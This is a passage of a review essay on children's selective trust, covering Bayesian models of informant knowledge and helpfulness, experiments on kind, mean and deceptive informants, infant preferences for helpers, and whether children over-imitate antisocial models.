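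Hermes and colleagues then paired the strong puppet with the accurate one. Both had done well, so a general impression could not help children choose between them. Some of the same children who had just shown a halo effect now picked the strong puppet to lift things and the accurate one to name things. These were the 46 of 75 who could say at the end which puppet was smart and which was strong. The other 29 chose at random, as one would expect if choosing well depends on having the concept of the trait.

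The 46 children knew the traits but still over-generalised when one puppet was plainly better than the other. Letting children answer "both" didn't prevent this either, although it removes the pressure to choose one puppet when neither has shown the relevant skill.

Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy explain the mixture with a dual-process account. By default, children quickly and automatically trust whoever seems better overall. They reason more slowly about specific traits when the quick process gives no answer and they have the necessary knowledge and concentration. Consistent with this account, children who were older or better at suppressing an automatic response chose more sensibly between the strong and the accurate puppet, but they were no less prone to the halo effect when one puppet was simply better.

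An account with two processes risks being able to explain almost any result. The researchers say their data are compatible with the account but are not proper evidence for it. They do make predictions that could turn out false. Children should answer faster when they rely on a general impression than when they reason, and they should find the faster answers harder to justify. Adults under time pressure should rely on the same general impressions.

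### Inferring knowledge and intentions

A wrong answer can come from someone who doesn't know the right one or from someone who doesn't want to give it. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of a learner who has to work out which it is while also learning the word. The model is Bayesian, which means that the learner starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it according to how well that possibility predicts what the informant says. If *s* is the object's true name, *w* is the word the informant uses, *k* is whether she is knowledgeable and *h* is whether she is helpful, then

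P(*s*, *k*, *h* | *w*) ∝ P(*w* | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*)

The left side is the probability of each combination of name, knowledge and helpfulness after the learner hears the word. It is proportional to how likely the informant would be to use that word if that combination were true, multiplied by how probable each part seemed beforehand. When the child already knows the object's name, as with a brush, *s* is fixed and she learns only about the informant from the word. When she doesn't know the name, as with a squeegee, she has to infer it together with the informant's knowledge and helpfulness.

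To work out how likely an informant is to use a word, the learner considers what the informant might believe, *b*, and adds up the possibilities:

P(*w* | *s*, *k*, *h*) = Σ P(*w* | *b*, *h*) × P(*b* | *k*, *s*)

A knowledgeable informant believes the true name, while an ignorant one is equally likely to believe any of the available names. Shafto and colleagues assume that there are four. A helpful informant tends to choose the word most likely to make the listener share her belief, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid that word.

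As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are only three kinds of informant. One is knowledgeable and helpful, and is right 95% of the time. One is ignorant, and is right 25% of the time, like someone guessing among four options. One knows the answer but is deceptive, and is right 5% of the time. The ignorant informant's intentions don't matter, because someone who steers listeners away from a random belief is also right 25% of the time. The child thinks a stranger is probably the first kind, but is even surer that a woman she knows to be kind isn't a deceiver. The stranger and the kind woman then each misname four familiar objects.

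| | Stranger, before | Stranger, after four errors | Kind woman, before | Kind woman, after four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 0.70 | about 0 | 0.77 | about 0 |
| Ignorant | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Deceptive | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Probability that her next claim is right | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The stranger's figures come from multiplying each starting probability by the chance that such an informant would be wrong four times in a row. This gives 0.2 × 0.75⁴, or 0.063, for the ignorant informant, 0.1 × 0.95⁴, or 0.081, for the deceptive one, and 0.7 × 0.05⁴, or nearly zero, for the knowledgeable and helpful one. Dividing each product by their total gives 0.44, 0.56 and nearly zero. The probability that the next claim is right is then 0.44 × 0.25 + 0.56 × 0.05, or 0.14.

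After the same four errors, the stranger looks more likely than not to be a deceiver, while the kind woman looks ignorant. The kind woman's next claim is somewhat more likely to be right than the stranger's, but at 0.23 it is still no better than a guess. Kindness makes a much bigger difference once the informant can find something out. Suppose that an ignorant informant means well, and each woman now looks into a box and says what is inside. An informant who was only ignorant is now right 95% of the time, while a deceiver still misleads. The child should believe the stranger with probability 0.44 and the kind woman with probability 0.86.

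Fusaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Brosseau-Liard and Birch in which four- and five-year-olds met an accurate and an inaccurate speaker, who then disagreed about what was in a box. The children believed whichever speaker had looked inside, regardless of how accurately she had named things before. This is hard to explain by a general impression of each speaker, and it suggests that the children attributed the wrong names to ignorance rather than deceit. The children at the science museum seem to have done the same, since they didn't think the inaccurate puppet was any less nice. If children usually interpret errors about words this way, such errors do little to make them doubt a person's goodwill, and probably little to stop them from adopting her morals.

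Three-year-olds depart from this kind of reasoning. In the illustration, an informant who names three objects correctly and one wrongly should have a 0.90 chance of being right next time, far higher than that of an informant who names all four wrongly. Three-year-olds in Buffalo showed no preference between two such women.

Shafto and colleagues fitted their full model to four published experiments, including those in which Pasquini and colleagues varied informants' accuracy and Corriveau and Harris used children's own teachers. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with four-year-olds' choices. It fitted best when it assumed that children start with a probability of 0.6 that an informant is helpful and 0.6 that she is knowledgeable. For three-year-olds, the best value for helpfulness was 0.9. This higher value would explain why three-year-olds went on trusting a puppet after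 an adult had called it a liar, when most four-year-olds didn't.

This explanation of the age difference is plausible, but the model's fit supports it less than it appears to. Shafto and colleagues let the three-year-olds' expectation of helpfulness vary but held their expectation of knowledge at the four-year-olds' value, so they didn't test whether changing the expectation of knowledge would explain the difference equally well. They also acknowledge that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar". They present the model as an analysis of what a sensible learner would conclude and make no claim about how a child's brain reaches its conclusions, so a child could reach similar answers by cruder means.

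In the 2026 study *Trusting Wisely?*, 96 children aged six to eleven played 40 rounds of a game in which they could share with a trustworthy partner and an untrustworthy one. Their choices fitted a simple rule in which each child starts with some expectation and adjusts it after every round, by smaller amounts as the game goes on. Like the Bayesian model, this rule includes prior expectations, but it doesn't require a theory of why a partner behaved badly.

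### Speakers who are never wrong

An informant can avoid errors by saying nothing informative. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, asked whether children recognize this. In the main condition of their first study, 115 children in and around Paris, aged about four to eleven, heard two animal puppets explain invented words. One said "a dibleur is a dibleur", and the other said "a dibleur is a bird". The first statement has to be true, but the second could be false, and the children couldn't check it.

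Children preferred the puppet who risked being wrong to the one who stated empty truths. They asked her and believed her more often, and 98 of 114 said she was the better explainer. They also favoured her afterwards, when both puppets gave names for unfamiliar objects. Four-year-olds showed the preference on some measures, and five-year-olds on all of them. The preference reversed among another 110 children, who heard one puppet state empty truths and the other say things the children knew to be false, such as that a bird is a shoe.

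The result makes more sense if children infer what a speaker knows than if they only count errors. A child who only counted errors should have trusted the speaker whose statements were true but uninformative in both conditions, or at least had no reason to reject her in the first. Anyone can say that a dibleur is a dibleur, so saying it is no evidence of knowledge. A helpful person who knew more would have said more, so the uninformative answer is mildly suspicious.

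In a second study, Bernard and colleagues asked 159 children directly which of two speakers knew more. The children chose the one who said that dibleurs are birds over the one who said that dibleurs are dibleurs, and the one who added "with a very long yellow beak" over the one who stopped at birds. From about age five, they chose the more informative speaker even when the other's answer was equally long but added only obvious details, such as that the birds have eyes and a beak, so they weren't just choosing whoever talked the most. They may still have been using a simple rule that more information means more knowledge, without understanding why it usually holds.

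Either way, a speaker can exploit the habit by making up details that the listener can't tell are false. Bernard and colleagues note that language models can quickly give informative answers in many fields, and so may seem highly competent before anyone has checked whether those answers are right.

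## Kind, mean and deceptive informants

Children can learn little about whether a speaker means well from hearing the speaker call a brush by the wrong name, so we need experiments that vary goodwill directly. These experiments matter more to the argument about values than the ones on accuracy, because someone who sets a bad moral example may still name objects correctly.

Psychologists usually call a well-meaning informant benevolent, but the word is ambiguous. It can mean that she is pleasant, that she treats other people well, or that she intends to tell this listener the truth. Informants often have some of these qualities without the others. A con man is pleasant but means to deceive, and a doctor who is rude to the nurses may still give her patient a truthful diagnosis. Only honest intent bears directly on whether to believe someone, and manner and conduct are at best evidence of it.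 A child who hears that a puppet is "mean" could take the word in any of these senses, so the details of each experiment matter.

### Preferring a kind speaker and recognising a lie

Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, children as young as three preferred a benevolent speaker's testimony to a malevolent speaker's.

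In the second study, the children learned that a speaker was a "big liar who always tells lies" (Hoff, 2016, *Young Children's Source Monitoring and Selective Learning from Problematic Individuals*). Three-year-olds still accepted what the liar said, and children understood that it was false only from the age of four. In the third study, the children learned only that the speaker meant to deceive them, and had to work out that the speaker's claim would be false. This ability appeared at around four and improved until about six.

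A child can prefer a kind speaker without knowing what a lie is, because she only has to like that speaker more or expect better things from them. But if a known liar says that a sweet is in the red box, she has to treat the claim as false and infer that the sweet is in the other box. If she knows only that the speaker wants to trick her, she must also realise that people trick each other by saying false things. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these are three separate abilities that develop at different times.

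Three-year-olds prefer the kind speaker, but they can still believe a deceiver when nobody else is speaking. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, describe an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which three- and four-year-olds had to find a sticker under one of two bowls while a woman pointed to one of them. The children knew that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they guessed wrong. She pointed to the empty bowl ten times in a row, and the youngest children never learned to choose the other one.

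Three-year-olds do learn to avoid the wrong place when the informant marks it with an unfamiliar signal instead of pointing. Mascaro and Sperber (2019), in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, tested whether this apparent distrust is real. They told 25 three- and four-year-olds that a puppet was mean and didn't want them to find a woollen pompom. The puppet then put a square of paper on one of two boxes, always the empty one. In the first two rounds, before the children had seen where the pompom was, they chose the marked box 62% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. By the ninth and tenth rounds, they chose it 16% of the time.

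The researchers then brought in a new, nice puppet who wanted the children to find the pompom. The children chose the box she marked only 20% of the time, although children who had learned to distrust the mean puppet should have believed the nice one. Another 12 children, who had met only the nice puppet, chose the marked box 62.5% of the time. A second study that used an arrow instead of the paper gave the same result.

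Mascaro and Sperber infer that the children still trusted the mean puppet and, assuming it was informing them, decided that the paper marker meant "it isn't here". A simpler explanation is that repeated feedback had taught the children to open the unmarked box, whoever did the marking. Either way, hearing before every round that the puppet was mean had little visible effect on what they did.

### Why three-year-olds miss deception

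One of the three explanations Mascaro and Morin consider is that three-year-olds can't stop themselves from following a confident speaker. But children of that age reject a confident speaker who contradicts what they can see, and five studies by Heyman and colleagues found no robust correlation between children's self-control and their vigilance towards deception.

Two-year-olds already make jokes by misnaming things and contradict what other people say, so it also seems unlikely that three-year-olds lack the concept of a false statement or a false belief.

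Mascaro and Morin favour a third explanation, that three-year-olds have most of the necessary abilities but don't expect to need them. They point out that children of this age also miss opportunities to deceive others. Three-year-olds can easily point to an empty box when asked, but they tend to point to the full one in a game they could win by pointing to the empty one. They also announce where they are going to hide when playing hide-and-seek.

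*Epistemology for Beginners* links children's growing suspicion to spending more time with peers, who are more likely than caregivers to deceive them in harmful ways. Children can also choose among peers, which they mostly can't do with caregivers, so it becomes useful to know who has a bad reputation. The timing fits, but so much else changes between the ages of three and five that timing alone is weak evidence. If this account is right, children are least protected against bad intentions when caregivers do most of the teaching.

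### Disliking someone and still learning from them

Most people a child should avoid aren't labeled as such, so she has to judge them by what they do. In a study by Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman that Hoff describes, three- to five-year-olds watched someone help or trick a series of people who were looking for a sticker. When the children then searched for a sticker themselves, the four- and five-year-olds rejected the trickster's advice, but the three-year-olds didn't. The trickster's bad conduct was itself deception, so it was strong evidence of how the trickster would treat the child.

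Cruelty or selfishness is less direct evidence about honesty. Doebel and Koenig (2013) compared informants who kept moral norms with informants who broke them. Mascaro and Morin cite their work among the studies in which young children learned more readily from a benevolent informant. Doebel and Koenig distinguish discrimination, which is telling who behaved well, from learning, which is accepting one person's information more readily than the other's, and a child might be able to tell who behaved well without favoring that person's information.

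Several other studies have found such a gap. Hoff describes one by Hetherington, Hendrickson and Koenig in which preschoolers saw a member of their own group behave antisocially. The children liked this person less and were less willing to share with them, but still preferred this person's information to that of a neutral member of another group.

In *Trait or testimony* (2019), 123 children aged four to eight heard about a nice person who criticised a painting and a mean person who praised it. The children endorsed the mean person's opinion and chose to ask that person about a future painting, but they wanted to be friends with the nice one. The preference for the positive opinion grew with age. The children's feelings about each person therefore did not decide all their choices. But they may just prefer praise to criticism, in which case the study shows that the content of a claim can outweigh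 the character of the person making it.

In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, an experimenter kept or broke her commitments to children. Her behaviour affected the children's decisions about whether to wait and how much to share, but not whose claims they accepted about where an object was. The researchers found this puzzling, because the experimenter who broke her commitments had been inaccurate and had also shown a lack of goodwill. But the children's choices between conflicting claims were no better than chance in any condition, even when she had given them no reason to distrust her. The test may therefore have been too weak to detect any effect on learning.

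It is also unclear whether children favor kind people or avoid mean ones. Pairing a kind person with a mean one can't distinguish these possibilities; an experiment would have to pair each of them with someone neutral. Hetherington and colleagues did include a neutral person, but that person belonged to another group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of conduct from that of group membership.

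Memory studies suggest that children remember bad conduct better than good. Hoff introduced preschoolers to people described as smart, nice, not smart or not nice, and the children remembered the negative descriptions better. She also cites work by Baltazar, Shutts and Kinzler in which four-year-olds recognised nice and mean people's faces equally well, but remembered the mean people's character and actions better. These findings fit the argument in *Content counts* (2020) that children's social learning follows different patterns for positive and negative information. However, children can remember a person well without that person affecting what they believe.

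Hoff's second experiment did test learning. Preschoolers preferred to ask and believe competent and moral people. After a delay, they also remembered more of the facts these people had told them, and were better at remembering who had told them each fact. So although children are good at remembering who is bad, they are worse at remembering which facts came from that person. When they remember a bad informant's claim, they are less likely to remember a reason to doubt it. But they remember fewer of those claims, which limits the harm.

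### Kindness against competence

The kind informants discussed so far had no obvious disadvantage, but children often have to choose between someone pleasant and someone who knows more. *When do children trust the expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013) reports three experiments on this choice, and *Young children trust kindness over expertise* (Jarrett, 2013) describes them in more detail.

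In the first experiment, 48 children aged three to five met a pair of male twins, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles. The men gave conflicting names for obscure objects from one field or the other. Three-year-olds had trouble siding with the relevant expert, and four- and five-year-olds showed only a modest preference for him.

In the second, the same experts were either nice or nasty, which Jarrett says they showed through facial expression, tone of voice and body language. Children believed the nicer man 70% of the time. They favoured the relevant expert only if he was also nice.

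The children might have thought that an expert on eagles would know about bicycles too, so Landrum and colleagues replaced one expert with a man they described as lacking relevant expertise. Children still chose the nicer man's answers 62% of the time when he was the non-expert, and 65% when he was the expert, so expertise made almost no difference. They also credited the nice non-expert with knowledge, which looks like the halo effect that Hermes and colleagues found with puppets.

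In an experiment by Lane, Gelman and Wellman, which Hoff describes, only the people described as mean, dishonest or not smart had looked inside a closed box. Three-year-olds were still more likely to think that the people described as nice, honest or smart knew what was in it.

The same three psychologists later got different results. Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015), in *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, tested 187 three- to five-year-olds with two informants who gave conflicting names for new objects. One was competent but mean, and the other was incompetent but nice. The children endorsed both equally when the researchers conveyed competence by describing the informants' past behavior, but sided with the competent, mean informant when the researchers used a trait label instead.

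Tong and colleagues pooled studies of how informants' knowledge and social characteristics affect children's trust. When informants differed only socially, children favoured the one with positive social characteristics, and the pooled effect was medium to large, as it was for knowledge. When the two cues conflicted, three-year-olds didn't reliably favour the more knowledgeable informant, but children aged four to six consistently did. Social characteristics include more than kindness, so the pooled result doesn't show that children favour knowledge over kindness in particular.

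Much of the apparent conflict may come from differences in how easily children could tell who was competent. In Landrum's experiments, they had to recognise that an unfamiliar object had something to do with eagles, then infer that an eagle expert would know its name. The youngest children struggled with this even when neither man was nasty. In Johnston's study, trait labels made that inference unnecessary, and children chose the competent person. Their choices were also related to their ability to evaluate competence, but not to their ability to evaluate benevolence. On this reading, many children want the person who knows more, and choose the kinder person when they can't tell who that is.

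In all three of Landrum's experiments, children found it harder to choose the relevant expert's claim than to credit him with knowledge. Some of them seem to have known who the expert was and still sided with the other man, so difficulty in judging competence can't be the whole explanation. The age pattern is clearer in the meta-analysis than in the individual studies. Landrum and Johnston both included four- and five-year-olds, yet in several of their experiments children didn't favor the more competent informant.

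An informant's intentions can conflict with her results. Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman showed five- and six-year-olds people who had meant to help or trick someone, and whose information had turned out well or badly. According to Hoff, the children considered both intention and outcome. Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018), in *Why should I trust you?*, add that the children gave more weight to past accuracy. By that age, children seem to trust someone with worse intentions and a better record over a well-meaning person who keeps getting things wrong.

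### Liars and people who are merely mean

If children distrust mean people because they expect to be misled, they should distrust known liars even more. The University of Girona's *Trusting the vigilant* summarises a study in which Mazzarella and colleagues (2026) gave children aged four to seven three tasks with dishonest informants described in different ways. The children were less likely to trust informants described as lying or having antisocial intentions than those described simply as mean. Their vigilance improved with age.

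This fits the earlier experiments by Mascaro and Sperber, and shows that children don't treat all bad qualities alike. They seem to pay more attention to information about honesty. But a child may also like a liar less than a mean person, and she would then rank them the same way if she just believed people in proportion to how much she liked them.

Mazzarella and colleagues also asked whether children care how careful an informant is about her sources. From the age of four to five, children were more likely to trust someone who had been wary of a dishonest person than someone who had believed them. This is harder to explain by dislike, because a gullible person isn't obviously unpleasant. The child has to see that a gullible informant might pass on someone else's lie.

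Children may still find ignorance a clearer reason for doubt than ill will. *Young children show more vigilance against individuals with poor knowledge* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2018) reports three experiments in which children were more vigilant towards people who knew little than towards people with antisocial motives. An ignorant person can't help much, whereas an ill-disposed person who knows the answer may or may not give it. But children would also show this pattern if they were simply slower to understand deception, and the pattern is unhelpful for learning values, where the danger lies mostly in what people want.

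### Working out that someone has a reason to lie

Real deceivers rarely announce their intentions, so a listener often has to infer them from what the speaker stands to gain. Stengelin and colleagues tested whether children do this without being warned. In their game, 47 five-year-olds and 48 seven-year-olds had to find a ball in one of two boxes to win a sticker. In the cooperative version, the other player also got a sticker if the child found the ball. In the competitive version, the other player got one only if the child failed. After six practice rounds without hints, a puppet took over as the other player and saw where the ball was hidden. When the experimenter left the room, the puppet whispered a hint naming the empty box. The experimenter then came back and sent the puppet out, so the child could choose in private. In a second round, the puppet named the other box, but both boxes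 held a ball, so the child won a sticker either way. The table shows how many children ignored each hint.

| | Cooperative puppet, first hint | Competitive puppet, first hint | Cooperative puppet, second hint | Competitive puppet, second hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 0 of 24 | 6 of 23 | 13 of 24 | 20 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Both age groups were more suspicious of the competitive puppet, so they partly understood why its interests mattered. But most five-year-olds and just over half of the seven-year-olds believed it the first time. All the children had answered questions about who would win a sticker in each case, so failing to understand the rules doesn't explain their trust.

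A single wrong hint affected children's trust more than the puppet's incentives had. Stengelin and colleagues conclude that after being misled once, children judged the puppet by its record and disregarded its motives. This describes the seven-year-olds well. Among the five-year-olds, 20 of 23 rejected the competitive puppet's second hint but only 13 of 24 rejected the cooperative puppet's, so motives may still have mattered to them, though the study was too small to settle this. One seven-year-old girl rejected the first hint but followed the second because she expected the puppet to anticipate her distrust and tell the truth.

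Children seemed more suspicious in earlier experiments. In one by Sher, Koenig and Rustichini, about half of the five-year-olds doubted an adult who would profit from misleading them, and by seven almost all the children chose the opposite box from the one the adult suggested. But the rules of that game made clear that the adult's hint could be true or false, which may have made the children wary. Stengelin's puppet offered its hint unasked, which is closer to the way people usually deceive each other.

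Sensitivity to incentives also appears in children outside the West. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that children in an indigenous community in Namibia mistrusted peers whose interests opposed their own, but did not deceive them. This does not fit well with the idea that children learn to distrust others as they learn to lie.

### Whether it is reasonable to distrust a mean person

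Meanness can be a good reason for doubt. Someone who enjoys upsetting people may also enjoy misleading them, and in the Bayesian model of Shafto and colleagues, a learner who thinks an informant is unhelpful should expect more false statements from her. This justifies trusting a mean person somewhat less than a kind one who knows just as much, but it doesn't justify preferring a kind person who knows nothing.

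Suppose that the nasty eagle expert always knows the right name and is wrong only when he chooses to mislead, while the nice man guesses among four names and is right a quarter of the time. The child should then side with the nice man only if she thinks the expert misleads people more than three-quarters of the time. Even if the nice man could narrow it down to two names, she would have to expect the expert to lie more than half the time. A scowl and an unfriendly voice hardly justify that much suspicion. A child who doubts that the nasty man is an expert needs less suspicion to reject him, but the children in Landrum's study were fairly good at crediting the relevant expert with knowledge.

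So children probably prefer the nice non-expert in good part because they have a good general impression of him or dislike the other man. Dislike can't explain everything, because children sometimes accept information from people they don't want as friends, and they distrust liars more than people who are merely mean. It would help to test children with a mean person who gains by telling them the truth. Children should believe this person if they reason about honesty, but not if they go by whom they like.

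Stengelin's puppet did nothing unpleasant but had an obvious reason to mislead, and 17 of 23 five-year-olds believed it. But three-year-olds already prefer a benevolent speaker to a malevolent one. The tasks are not strictly comparable, since the younger children chose between two speakers. Still, children seem to respond to signs of kindness and meanness well before they can reliably tell who has a motive to deceive them.

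A preference for kind informants would protect a child's values unevenly. It would make her less receptive to someone openly hostile, but she would still readily trust a charming adult with cruel opinions and most of the relatives she is fond of. Landrum and colleagues found this bias troubling because a friendly appearance may be a "carefully crafted act of manipulation".

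## Whether children copy antisocial models

Children learn how to behave from what people do as well as from what they say. A boy who watches his uncle push to the front of every queue may pick up the habit, even though his uncle has made no claim that he could doubt. Children are often wary of what mean people tell them, but this would protect their values only if they were also choosy about whose actions and tastes they copy.

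### Tastes in food

The clearest sign that children are selective about whom they copy comes from a study of food choices. In *Who Knows What's Good to Eat?*, Hamlin and Wynn (2012) showed 16-month-olds how puppets reacted to two unfamiliar foods. Some puppets had earlier behaved kindly, some had behaved antisocially, and some were new to the infants. When the infants chose what to eat, they took account of the kind and unknown puppets' reactions, but not the antisocial puppets' reactions.

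The infants followed the unknown puppets as well as the kind ones, which suggests that they were avoiding mean models rather than favouring kind ones.

It is less clear why the infants ignored the antisocial puppets. Hamlin and Wynn point out that we may disregard people because they mean us harm or because we don't want to be like them. If the infants suspected harm, they were judging the puppets as sources of information about food, much as older children judge sources of names. If they didn't want to resemble the puppets, they were rejecting them as models, which would come closer to supporting the argument about values.

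Most other influences on children's tastes have little to do with anyone's character. *Understanding Infants' and Children's Social Learning About Foods* (Shutts, Kinzler and DeJesus, 2013) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds from English-speaking homes were willing to try foods from both an English speaker and a French speaker, but reached for the English speaker's food when they had to choose. Toddlers accept unfamiliar food more readily from their mothers than from strangers, and young children pick foods endorsed by people of their own gender. In a classic study by Leann Birch, children who disliked a vegetable came to like it more after sitting for four days with peers who liked it.

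Children may even be less selective about whom they trust on food than on other things. In another experiment that Shutts and colleagues describe, preschoolers heard adults praise foods and stickers, and the children had judged some of these adults unreliable. The children were more likely to choose a new food than a new sticker when an unreliable adult had praised it. If children are less selective in this way, their tastes depend heavily on the people around them, who are mostly family.

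### Whether infants prefer helpers

Infants can ignore an antisocial puppet's tastes only if they have noticed how it treated others. The best-known evidence that they notice is a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants aged six and ten months watched a wooden block with glued-on eyes struggle to climb a hill, while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants then tended to reach for the helper.

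The largest attempt to replicate this finding failed. Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed the choices of 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who watched the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants watched characters push an inanimate object up or down, to check whether infants simply like whoever pushes things uphill. Of these, 55.85% chose the character who pushed up. Neither figure differs reliably from 50% or from the other. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

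The researchers originally reported that infants who had habituated, meaning they had watched the same events until their attention dropped, seemed more likely to choose the character who helped or pushed up. A defender of the preference could have taken this as evidence that it appears once infants have properly taken in the scene. In a correction published in May 2025, the researchers explain that the statistic described only the infants who had watched the inanimate object. Habituation had no reliable effect across both groups. The correction doesn't change the main percentages or the conclusions.

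In a smaller replication, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with animated films. Half of their infants, 16 of 32, reached for the helper. This failure to replicate is hard to blame on careless procedure, because Hamlin herself gave them detailed advice.

Other scenes have given better results. In *Friend or Foe?* (2014), Buon and colleagues used human actors. One comforted a girl and shoved a backpack, while the other shoved the girl and comforted the backpack, so both showed the same amount of aggression and comfort. Ten-month-olds more often took a toy from the actor who had comforted the girl.

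In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a puppet bear that dropped its ball. One rabbit puppet always rolled the ball back, while another always ran off with it. Of 24 infants, 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. They averaged 10.1 seconds on it and 6.6 on the other.

A 2018 meta-analysis estimated that 68% of infants and toddlers choose the helper, but it also found signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished and that some laboratories got stronger effects than others. Woo and colleagues maintain that the preference still appears in meta-analyses that include the failed replications. The hill task now looks like poor evidence for the preference, but infants may understand a stolen ball better than a blocked climb.

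Even so, such a preference would not help them much in everyday life, where few people are always kind or always unkind. In their second experiment, Woo and colleagues showed 48 infants one rabbit that always did the same thing and another that did the opposite four times before switching once. In the planned analysis, infants looked reliably longer at the rabbit that had helped more often. In an analysis added later, the preference was not reliable, and only 27 of the 48 infants looked more at that rabbit. When the uncharacteristic act came first, the infants showed no sign of telling the rabbits apart.

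### Copying a helper or a hinderer

In *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents*, Vaporova and Zmyj (2020) tested both preference and imitation, because children might prefer looking at helpers without copying them. They showed 55 infants aged 9 or 14 months films of a girl puppet trying to open a box with a rattle inside. One toy cow helped her lift the lid and another slammed it shut. The infants then chose between the cows. Afterwards, each infant watched one of the cows pull a mitten off a toy mouse's paw, shake it and put it back, and then had 90 seconds to play with the mouse.

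Only 23 of 52 infants chose the helpful cow, and the infants copied the hinderer as much as the helper. When 34 four-year-olds watched the same films, 15 of the 32 who made a choice preferred the helper. The four-year-olds who had watched the helper copied an average of 1.56 of three possible actions, and those who had watched the hinderer copied 1.64.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that children don't care whom they copy, because the four-year-olds may not have known which cow was the helper. The cows differed only in the colour of their T-shirts, and when an experimenter asked which one had helped, 17 of 32 children answered correctly, about as many as would by guessing. Adults who watched the same films all identified the helper, so the events themselves were clear.

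The infant results also have weaknesses. Vaporova and Zmyj calculate that they would have needed 99 infants to reliably detect a preference as strong as the meta-analysis suggests. Infants also tended to reach for whichever cow was on their right, which could hide a weak preference for the helper. No group played with the mouse without a demonstration, so we don't know how much of what the infants did with the mitten was copying. Although the experiment doesn't support selective copying, it therefore gives little evidence against it.

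### Copying pointless actions

A better test would use a model whose bad behaviour is obvious to children, and actions that children have no practical reason to copy. Children do copy such actions. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, three- and four-year-olds watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, then copied even the steps that visibly did nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the useless steps.

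Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, review the main explanations for why children copy unnecessary actions. Children may copy everything first and drop the useless parts later, which makes sense because people usually have a reason for what they do. They may also copy to bond with the person they are watching, or because they think the unnecessary actions are part of the proper method. If children copy to bond or to follow a norm, they should be less willing to copy someone who has just behaved badly, whereas that behaviour shouldn't matter if they copy without thinking.

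Schleihauf and Hoehl think that children sometimes copy useless steps automatically and sometimes think first. Children copy a step without asking what it is for when it looks practical, like pressing a button on the box that holds the reward. They stop and think when the step plainly can't affect the box, like clapping, or when they have seen someone get the reward without the extra steps. They would consider whether they want to be like the model only after stopping to think.

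To test this, three experimenters sat down to colour pictures with a five-year-old at a German day-care centre. The first proudly showed her picture to the others. The second said she would tear it up, then ripped it to pieces and threw them in the bin. The third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture.

The child then saw a transparent box of golden marbles that she could exchange for stickers. Either the helper or the woman who had torn up the picture showed her how to get one out. The demonstrator first performed four useless actions: she clapped, pushed a lever back and forth, tapped a magnetic rod against her palm and pressed a button with the rod. She then used the rod to lift out a marble. She told the child to do it however she liked, and both women left the room. After the child's turn, the other woman showed her the short method, using only the rod, and the child had a second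 turn alone. The table shows how many of the four useless actions children performed on average.

| | First turn, after the long method | Second turn, after the short method |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-tearer showed the long method, helper the short one (33 children) | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Helper showed the long method, picture-tearer the short one (28 children) | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| No demonstration (28 children, one turn only) | 0.6 | |

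On the first turn, children who watched the woman who had torn up the picture were far more likely to perform her actions than children who had seen no demonstration. The difference was clearest with the button, which 22 of 33 children pressed after she did, compared with 3 of 28 in the other group. Fear is an unlikely explanation, since she had left the room. The children had probably noticed what she did to the picture. Schleihauf and Hoehl didn't check this, but they note that in earlier work three-year-olds were reluctant to help an adult they had seen harm someone.

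The model's antisocial behaviour may still have made a difference. Children copied about half an action more from the helper than from the picture-tearer. The gap wasn't statistically reliable, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of that kind. Much of the gap came from tapping the rod, which 15 of 28 children copied from the helper and 8 of 33 from the picture-tearer. This fits the researchers' theory, because tapping is one of the steps that should make children stop and think. But clapping is another such step, and it showed little difference, so the result for tapping may be due to chance.

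The second turn supports the theory less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Children who had learned the long method from the helper still performed more useless actions than children who had seen no demonstration, but those who had learned it from the picture-tearer no longer reliably did. Schleihauf and Hoehl infer that children considered the women's characters once they knew of two methods. Yet they found no reliable difference on the second turn when they compared the helper and picture-tearer groups directly. Their theory also predicts that the gap between these groups would grow after the short demonstration, but it shrank from 0.53 actions to 0.24. They acknowledge that the predicted pattern appeared only in the comparisons with children who saw no demonstration, and suggest that a model's past behaviour may matter little when it is unrelated to the task.

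### Loyalty to the group

Matti Wilks and colleagues tested whether children would still copy members of their own group who behaved badly. They put children aged four to eight into arbitrary teams, which psychologists call minimal groups. Henri Tajfel devised this method, and *Group conquers efficacy* reports that teenagers he divided at random or by their taste in art favoured their own side. In Wilks's study, as Schleihauf and Hoehl describe it, members of the child's own group behaved either well or badly. Someone from each group then showed a different way to complete a task, and both ways were equally inefficient. Most children copied their own group's method, regardless of how its members had behaved.

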